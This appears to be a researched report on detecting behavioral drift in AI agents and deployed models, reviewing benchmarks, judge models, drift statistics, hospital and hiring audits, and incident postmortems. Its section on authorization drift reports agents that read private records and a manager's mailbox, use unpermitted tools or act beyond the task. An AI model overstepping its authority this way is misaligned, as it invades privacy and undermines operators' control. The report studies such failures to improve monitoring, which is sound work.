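Some recent benchmarks grade the route as well as the result. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those successes (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited, with some runs counted more than once. The share of successes that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest, so harder inputs could raise it even if the agent had not changed.

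*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. When these runs no longer counted as successes, the share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. However, the paper counts leaving a customer's question unanswered as a violation, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested. The paper also found faults in τ-bench itself, including accidental successes caused by the simulated customer.

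A high count of violations can also consist largely of trivial ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score contained a procedural violation. One common violation was combining text for the user with a tool call in the same message, which the instructions forbade. It appeared in 128 of 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and does not necessarily affect the user. A total count of violations is therefore a poor basis for an alert, and the operator needs a separate rate for each rule, for both versions of the agent.

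### Measuring the distance between two routes

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools from the arguments the agent passes to them and from the final reply. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds features of coding agents such as how often they test, repeat themselves or hit errors. For the refund agent, a comparison might cover these invented changes:

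| What to compare | Possible change | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Relies on memory instead of opening the return rules | Wrong decisions once the rules change |
| Order of steps | Pays, then checks eligibility | The shop has to recover wrong payments |
| Data accessed | Reads the full purchase history for every claim | Loss of privacy, even if the decision is right |
| Requests for approval | Stops asking an employee about large refunds | None until the first large mistake |
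| Length | Makes eight tool calls instead of five | Higher costs and a longer wait |

A single measure of distance can rank these changes badly. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the agent normally verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the return rules, checks eligibility, pays and replies. Skipping the eligibility check gives an edit distance of one. Reading the rules before looking up the order gives a distance of two, though it probably affects nobody. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tools both runs used by the number that at least one of them used. Swapping those two steps doesn't change it, but neither does paying before checking eligibility.

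Agents also vary from run to run without any update. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent setups twice on the same 50 tasks. One setup solved 27 tasks the first time and 24 the second, but it had lost seven and gained four, so the outcome changed on 22% of the tasks. The steps also differ between runs, so routes need a separate baseline for how much they vary when the version stays the same.

A longer route can be a healthy response to a change in the agent's environment. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analyzed 7,040 tasks across 20 models. Agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use before their environment changed, 12.7 on the first task the change affected, and 11.2 by the fourth. In the same study, two models from one provider both made about 13 or 14 calls to the current environment, but GPT-5.4 looked up earlier records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. Whether such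 a difference would matter depends on whose records the agent reads and whether it is allowed to read them.

Some detours predict failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs were slightly closer to the set of tool calls that successful runs share, with a Jaccard similarity 0.06 higher. Part of this gap may exist because the shared set is defined by the successful runs. But the gap appeared only in the second half of the runs, and after a call outside the set, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

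### Faults that never reach the reply

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk to test whether judge models detect faulty steps. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure much like the one above, and its payment tool will refund an order even if the agent never checked eligibility. Mohammadi copied correct runs by a scripted agent and planted one fault in each copy, making 50 copies for each of six fault types. Four of the types leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

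The share of faults a judge flags can be misleading, because a judge that flags most runs will also flag most faulty ones. Mohammadi therefore uses paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{its clean original})$$

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
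|---|---|---|---|
| Eight written rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The last column covers only the pairs in which the judge read both runs, so it differs slightly from the gap between the other two. On the four types that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was zero. The same model caught all 200 of these faults when it checked every step. It was much worse at checking the reply. It always caught one of the four invented promises to customers, but it caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

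The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs had faults, nearly half of its alarms could be false. The test also used faults planted in scripted runs, and a real agent's mistakes may be harder to recognize.

The experiment also shows that rigid rules can flag acceptable variation as a fault. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the agent to use its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed. A narrower rule, such as "check eligibility before paying", would leave the agent free to vary the other steps. Skipping that check does no harm when the customer is eligible, so the damage depends on how many ineligible claims arrive later.

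*AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which working teams used step-by-step checks. The system reported 23 regressions, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false. In one genuine case, a team had replaced a structured instruction with free text, and the agent began filling in account lookups less accurately, so the team reversed the edit within hours. The 12 borderline cases show how hard it is to tell whether a changed step matters. Similarly, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automated grader agreed with people less often about the process than about the outcome in all three settings.

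### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent may also complete every step the procedure requires and then take additional actions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks across seven domains, in 25,207 runs. Each task offers a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record the agent already has contains enough information to write it. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

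The table gives the four types of overstepping. The shares are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the timing is for all models.

| Boundary | What the agent does | Share of runs | Usual point in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information the task doesn't cover | 45% | 20–50% of the way through |
| Tool | Uses a tool it has no permission for | 14% | After 70% |
| Scope | Does more than the user asked | 13% | 60–80% |
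| Time | Continues after the task should have ended | 15% | 60–80% |

Agents overstepped most often in productivity and workspace tasks (50% of runs), followed by security (41%) and finance and e-commerce (40%), and least often in data and research (32%). They rarely needed to overstep, since at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary in 86% of the tasks the researchers analyzed.

These rates come from a stress test and are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest overstepping rate, 61%. The selection method may partly explain that rate. A person who audited 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

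"Drift" also has a different meaning here, referring to an agent that crosses a boundary during one task. An agent that always oversteps at the same rate therefore shows no behavioral drift, but an operator could compare two versions by running the same tasks on both. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B completed 91.9% of the tasks with an overstepping rate of 43%, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 91.7% with a rate of 55%. The models differ in size as well as release, but a company that switched between them and tracked only completed tasks would miss the 11-point difference in overstepping. Each model's overstepping rate varied by less than two points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs.

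A lower rate of overstepping isn't always an improvement, because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. When the researchers made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting, overstepping fell from 61% to 8% of runs. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The overstepping and completion rates should therefore be read together.

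These tests harmed nobody because all the records were invented. With real data, reading a manager's mailbox would invade someone's privacy even if the email turned out well. Cao, Zeng and colleagues link many of the oversteps to data-protection laws, most often the European rule that limits data to what a purpose requires, but they don't conclude that any run was illegal.

### What a long coding session changes

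Other changes are easy to measure but hard to connect with harm. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding assistants keep the same manner over long sessions. They copied a recorded session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence later answers. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but say it prefers Python after hours of debugging.

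The main comparison used 23 models and one Claude Code session with 9,643 agent steps. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. But a single session can't show how common the effect is, and most of the models were continuing a conversation that Claude had written.

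The researchers later expanded the test to 57 sessions. On Claude Sonnet 5, the model they used for this larger test, the average gap was 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed even about its direction, and a consensus of two judges put it near zero. The ranking of models was more stable. The shift was present at the earliest checkpoint and didn't grow as the session went on. Compaction, in which the software summarizes old messages to save space, changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average across 169 events.

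A stated preference for Python is probably harmless. The clearest practical problem appeared when the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the long session, four Claude models broke this format more often in chat, which could crash a program that expects only the command. The session did not make tool calls worse. The arguments in the next call were more accurate after the real session than after an unrelated one, probably because the real session contained the file names and error messages the agent needed.

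Session length is a feature of the case, so these results don't show behavioral drift either. But a shop could use the copying method in a paired replay, by giving both versions the same next message at several points in a long conversation. If the shop's software reads the reply, it should check the format separately from the decision.

### Detecting a shift from answers alone

Sometimes an operator sees only an agent's answers. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method for this that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ask every agent the same questions several times on each date, convert the answers into embeddings, and average the embeddings for each question. If $\bar X_n^{(t)}$ contains these averages for agent $n$ at time $t$, the distance between any two agents or dates is

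$$D = \bigl\lVert \bar X_n^{(t)} - \bar X_{n'}^{(t')} \bigr\rVert$$

The method uses these distances to place each agent, at each date, on a map with a few dimensions. To test whether an agent has moved, it shuffles that agent's answers between the two dates many times and checks whether the real movement is unusually large compared with the shuffled results. A faster test for groups compares where their members lie on the map at the two dates.

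The demonstration used 99 simulated members of the U.S. Congress. Each was the same small language model with access to one politician's tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the researchers asked 100 questions on each of three topics. For public health, the largest shifts clustered around the first two years of the Covid pandemic (p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for general politics (p = 0.11) and absent for questions about candy and chocolate (p = 0.96). A shop could also include claims that an update shouldn't affect, and compare the shift on those claims with the shift on the rest.

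In simulations, the test for single agents raised false alarms 5% to 10% of the time, although the intended rate was 5%. The agents changed somewhat on all three topics, so an alarm by itself means little. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless rewording from a consequential change or identify the cause. It also uses only the agents' answers, so it would miss it if an agent skipped a check but still gave the same answers.

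Averages can also hide other changes. If an agent replaces a consistent moderate answer with a mixture of two extremes, its average can stay the same. If two agents in a group exchange positions on the map, the group's overall distribution doesn't change, so the group test doesn't detect the swap.

### The claim of 86% detection

A behavioral fingerprint summarizes a whole trajectory as a short list of numbers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses 14 numbers, which cover how often the agent calls each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors, recoveries and cost. To compare two versions, Bhardwaj uses Hotelling's $T^2$ test. With $n_b$ old runs and $n_c$ new ones, average fingerprints $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$, and a matrix $S$ of how the features normally vary together, the statistic is

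$$T^2 = \frac{n_b n_c}{n_b + n_c}\,(\bar f_b - \bar f_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar f_b - \bar f_c)$$

The test combines small changes, and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. If four unrelated features each shift by half a standard deviation in either direction, the distance between the versions is one standard deviation, because $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect behavioral changes, while pass/fail tests had none. The design doesn't support that comparison. The agents passed every task throughout, so there was no change in pass rate for a pass/fail test to detect. Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce a fault into the agents, and describes experiments that do so as still in preparation. Without a known change, an alarm could be true or false, and the results include no false-alarm rate for the fingerprints. If the compared runs came from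 identical versions of an agent, the 86% would be the false-alarm rate.

The paper also gives 79% and 80% for the same experiment elsewhere. Another variant reaches 94% without new runs, but it can assess a new version only if that version produced the stored records. The tasks were short, with average outputs of about 100 to 600 tokens (word fragments).

Fingerprints may still prove useful, but their 14 numbers count tool calls without recording the order of the calls or whose data the agent read. An agent that started to pay before checking eligibility would have almost the same fingerprint as before. Longer apologies, however, could trigger an alarm. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose measuring how much each message influences the next. They too have yet to test their signal as a detector, and they note that a changed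 pattern can still produce acceptable answers.

### Composite scores bring the averaging problem back

*Agent Drift* proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into one score between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures form four groups:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

Here $C$ is the consistency of responses, $T$ is the pattern of tool use, $I$ is the coordination between agents, and $B$ covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions each.

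Suppose all the measures start at 1. If $B$ falls to zero, the index is 0.80. If $T$ falls to zero, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so the agent's use of tools could become completely unstable without triggering an alarm. Any two of the 12 measures could also fall to zero unnoticed, since none has a weight above 0.10. The paper describes the rate of human intervention as the ultimate indicator of drift, but gives it a weight of only about 0.067.

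Real systems would start below 1, which leaves less room for a drop to go unnoticed, but the difference is not always enough to help. If every measure starts at 0.94, losing $B$ still leaves the index at 0.752. The problem is worse when the drift affects only a small group of customers. If tool use became completely unstable for the 1% of claims in Portuguese, and the group score averaged over all claims, the index would fall by only 0.0025.

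The paper provides no real-world evidence that the threshold works. Its 847 workflows, correct answers and human interventions are all simulated. The fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and the median of 73 interactions before drift appears both come from that simulation. But its limitations section refers to data from financial-services applications and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which a reader could easily mistake for records of systems in use.

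A stability index also counts every change as a loss. If the shop corrects a faulty instruction and the agent starts checking eligibility every time, its tool use becomes less stable and its score may fall. The shop can avoid both problems by testing each measure separately and investigating what changed. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 measures, each test needs about 1.75 times as many cases as a single test would. If the agent must never skip a step, such as the eligibility check, the shop can simply count how often the agent skips it.

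## Long-run records of systems in use

Researchers controlled what changed in all of these experiments. Long-run records cover systems and cases that changed on their own over months or years, so they are better evidence of what happens in practice. But several things usually change at once, which makes the causes harder to separate.

### Eleven years of surgery records

The most detailed record of how models perform for different groups over time comes from U.S. veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 operations from 2013 to 2023. They used the 2013 cases to build three models that predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They scored the models every quarter from 2014 on, overall and by race and sex. They were looking for fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating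 AI-enabled tools* defines as performance that drifts differently in different groups.

The models follow the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons use. Their deployment was simulated using real patients and outcomes, and no doctor acted on the models' predictions.

One set of models stayed frozen. For the other set, a drift detector tracked calibration across all patients, and a procedure adjusted the risk estimates when calibration got worse. The procedure adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

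All three frozen models became less accurate and less well calibrated. The updates restored both measures for readmission, although the model then detected a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. For mortality and pneumonia, the updates stabilized calibration but didn't restore accuracy. The gaps between groups followed no single pattern.

| Outcome and gap | Frozen model | Updated model |
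|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Stayed near its first level |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so ended up larger |

The last row shows why a gap needs to be read together with the rates behind it. The frozen model's calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women, so the model looked fairer without improving for either group. The updates helped men more and brought the gap back. For the same outcome and groups, the accuracy gap widened while the calibration gap narrowed, so an operator who tracked only one gap could have reached the opposite conclusion from an operator who tracked only the other.

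Women had about 9% of the operations, so an update tuned to the overall figure will mostly fit men. Even this dataset was too small for some groups. It includes about 290 operations per quarter on Native American patients, which means about three deaths at a 1% death rate. Davis and colleagues therefore compared only Black and White patients. They describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%.

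A frozen model doesn't change, so its decline must come from changes in the patients, their care or the records. One possible reason is that kidney failure appeared in more cases, rising from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% in later years, while the death rate stayed at about 1%. A model that counts kidney failure as a sign of higher risk will therefore raise more false alarms. But the figures don't show whether patients were sicker and received better care, or whether hospitals simply recorded more diagnoses.

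### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to drift in language models in July 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

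Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers), the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The models listed the possible factors but mostly didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the default guess had changed and that the models had always been poor at testing for primes.

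The effect of such a switch on accuracy depends on the share of primes in the test. If that share is $s$, a model that always answers "prime" has accuracy $s$, and one that always answers "composite" has accuracy $1-s$.

| Test set | Always "prime" | Always "composite" | Net change (points) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | −100 | 100% |
| 500 primes, 500 composites | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
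| 500 composites | 0% | 100% | +100 | 100% |

On the balanced set, accuracy stays at 50% even though every answer changes. The all-prime test exaggerated the loss of ability, but a balanced test that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the drift. Scoring primes and composites separately would reveal it, because accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on primes and rises from 0% to 100% on composites.

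The real models were less extreme. In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revision that tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, much as the critics had said. But if the March version still labeled 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must also have labeled about 70% of the composites correctly, which doesn't fit a model that nearly always answers "prime".

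The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor. The March version could apparently reject many of these easy numbers, and the June version no longer did so with the same prompt. The switch in default answers therefore accounts for much of the original result, but not all of it.

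The other tasks in the study showed similar measurement problems. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The study didn't check whether the programs were correct without those marks. On 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two points but failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from behavior, which is what it does with the prompt it gets. They add that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts and software that worked before may stop working. Such a change is behavioral drift even if a new prompt may fix the problem.

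The study also questioned the same version again to measure how often its answers differed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the rates were 2.8% and 7.0%. The changes on prime numbers were far larger, but the two-point change on the puzzles is small enough that this variation matters.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

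Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled as different. Later researchers examined whether a model changes while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in next-word probabilities and asked four providers about some of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

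In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the words a model returns. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway also return the probabilities of those words. With randomness switched off, most prompts produce the same first word every time. For a few prompts, two words are so nearly tied for most likely that the first word varies between requests. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one of the words stops appearing.

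The researchers looked for such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each, and found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five tied prompts on each and sending every prompt three times a day. With only three answers, two exactly tied words will produce three matching answers a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that separated two stable periods of at least four days.

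They found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more frequent.

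A provider that sends only some requests to another model is harder to detect. If a tenth of the requests go to a compressed model that changes 12% of answers, only 1.2% of all answers change, about as many as Kübler and colleagues saw when they ran the same model twice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this case that applies to providers claiming to serve a particular open-weight model. With the same number of requests, it detected partial swaps more often than two standard tests. According to the paper, a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send those to the original model.

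### What changed in the answers

Hourly checks with tied prompts would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, but they show only that something changed. Researchers have to repeat substantive questions to learn what changed.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave four GPT models the same task over 18 months, which was to predict an electrical property of materials from their chemical formulas. GPT-4's typical error differed from its average by at most 9%, and GPT-4o's by at most 43%. The researchers traced the 43% difference to a change of endpoint on November 20, 2024. A model they had fine-tuned for the task still varied by 13%.

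*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a reversal in ChatGPT-5's behavior in long conversations. In August 2025, the model accessed through OpenAI's API showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar factor. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so a difference in procedure could have contributed, but GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes that explanation less likely. The provider can also change which version the name used for ChatGPT-5 refers to, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes.

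The evidence for a silent change to a dated version of GPT-4o is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the model as an evaluator for agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how closely the agents' preferences followed its judgments. This measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but a scoring script that could no longer parse the model's replies could also produce exact zeros. Raw replies from both months would help settle the question.

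Operators who repeat the same questions can still miss a change in a model if the score hides part of its behavior. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models about moral dilemmas in paired forms, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A standard check compares the two answers. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass this check, because its bias of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 was too small to distinguish from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a preference of +0.42 for whichever answer affirmed the question. An operator who tracked only the standard check could miss a change in this preference.

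### Separating the model from the news

The broadest record of commercial models comes from the 2024 U.S. presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models on most days from July to November. The study cost about $33,500, not counting research credits.

The researchers designed the questions to distinguish changes in a model from changes in the world. They included questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news, such as how the election process works, questions whose answers might, such as who will win, and questions unrelated to elections. Eight of the models also had no internet access, so events during the campaign couldn't directly affect their answers. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from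 the average answer to the same question.

Several models changed abruptly on particular days. On October 2, GPT-4o's answers shifted because OpenAI switched the general model name to a newer version. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models changed how they answered prediction questions but not how they described the election process. No announced update explains this change. The differences were small. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to apologize before declining to predict how men and women would vote. An average over all topics would have diluted a shift that appeared in only some of them.

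Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, especially as the researchers had requested dated versions of two of the Claude models. The study's own software may have caused the shift. The researchers replaced the Perplexity model on September 3, so they may have edited their code around then, although they report no other change. An operator who sees several unrelated models shift together should check the monitoring system first.

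### Yearly bias audits

Some records exist because the law requires them. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group defined by sex, race or both, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The law sets no passing mark, but U.S. regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

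Suppose an update in July makes a hiring tool stricter with women only.

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| July–December | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Whole year | 600 of 2,000 | 500 of 2,000 | 0.83 |

The yearly figure stays above 0.8, although the tool has selected women at two-thirds of the men's rate since July. If each audit covers a calendar year, the first audit to show the full effect will come about 18 months after the update. Pooling different jobs can also hide a change, if the tool starts selecting women at a lower rate for one job and a higher rate for another.

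A ratio also can't detect changes that affect every group equally. If the tool's selection rate falls from 40% to 20% for men and from 36% to 18% for women, the ratio stays at 0.9. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules require auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median of all candidates. If the tool lowers everyone's score by 20 points, the median falls too and the ratio doesn't change. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the law doesn't cover age or disability.

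Few employers have published such audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool.

The city's enforcement hasn't filled this gap. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city rarely looked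 for violations on its own initiative and didn't review bias audits adequately. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Researchers therefore can't yet use the published bias audits to estimate how often hiring tools drift.

### One fall in accuracy, three possible causes

Even a complete record may not show why a number moved. Suppose the refund shop's recorded accuracy on Portuguese claims falls from 90% to 80%. Each of these changes would produce that result by itself:

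| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Decides 90% of claims correctly | Decides 80% of the same kinds of claims correctly |
| The claims | 20% are hard | 60% are hard |
| The labels | Employees grade every decision correctly | Employees grade 12.5% of decisions wrongly |

In the second row, the agent gets 95% of easy claims and 70% of hard ones right in both periods. In the third, it still decides 90% of claims correctly, but wrong grades hide some correct decisions and excuse some errors. If a share $f$ of the grades is wrong, whatever the decision, the recorded accuracy is

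$$0.9\,(1-f) + 0.1\,f$$

which is 80% when $f$ is 12.5%. Collecting more claims would measure the fall more precisely but wouldn't reveal the cause.

The studies above could rule out some causes because the researchers kept something fixed. Chen and colleagues used the same numbers in March and June, and whether a number is prime never changes, so the model's behavior must have changed. Davis and colleagues kept the model frozen, which rules out a change in the model but not in the patients or the labels. For example, U.S. hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, and the switch could have changed which patients counted as having pneumonia. A hiring audit keeps neither the tool nor the applicants fixed and has no record of who deserved the job, so almost any cause could explain a change in its ratio.

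The shop can keep similar fixed points for comparison. If a frozen copy of the agent shows the same drop in performance on today's claims as the live agent, the claims or the labels have probably changed. Employees can then regrade some of last year's decisions without seeing the old grades. If they now mark more of those decisions as wrong, the grading standard has changed.

A system in use can also change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model flags as likely to return, fewer of them will return, and correct warnings will look like false alarms. A model that prompts more effective care could therefore appear to be getting less accurate. This problem did not affect the models in the veterans' study because no doctor acted on their predictions.

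## Incidents that the operators' own measurements missed

Long-run records often show that a system changed but not why. A company investigating its own failure can usually name the cause, because it knows what it altered and when. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their findings on four incidents in which people noticed a change that the company's metrics had either missed or shown as an improvement.

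### A fault in 0.8% of requests and 30% of users

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve the models. From August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

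On September 9, the company's status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), described the bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of requests over the whole period, but not of Claude Code users. If each request has an independent chance $p$ of going wrong, a user who sends $m$ requests meets the fault at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

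At a fault rate of 0.8% per request, the chance of encountering the fault at least once reaches 30% after 45 requests. An agent sends many requests per task, and a 20-request task would encounter it about 15% of the time.

The routing errors weren't independent. Anthropic describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 800 of the 100,000 requests are misrouted. The number of people affected depends on how those 800 are spread across users.

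| How the misrouted requests fall | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | About 552 (55%) | 1.4 |
| In runs of 20, each run hitting a different user | 40 (4%) | 20 |
| On every request from a few users | 8 (0.8%) | 100 |

An operator who counts only requests can't tell these situations apart. The eight users in the last row would find the product broken, while most of the 552 in the first row might notice nothing, since Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic says this recovery is one reason its evaluations missed the problem. Claude would probably find it harder to recover from a run of misrouted messages, so an evaluation made up of separate short tasks could also understate the damage.

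Breaking the data down by platform would have narrowed the search. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests through Google's Vertex AI. A company using Claude through Vertex AI could therefore have found no sign of the problem even with perfect monitoring of its agent.

Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26, while the first was still active. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word fragment, depending on unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a paired replay with a single run per case could easily have missed this bug. Because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't suggest a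 single cause. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

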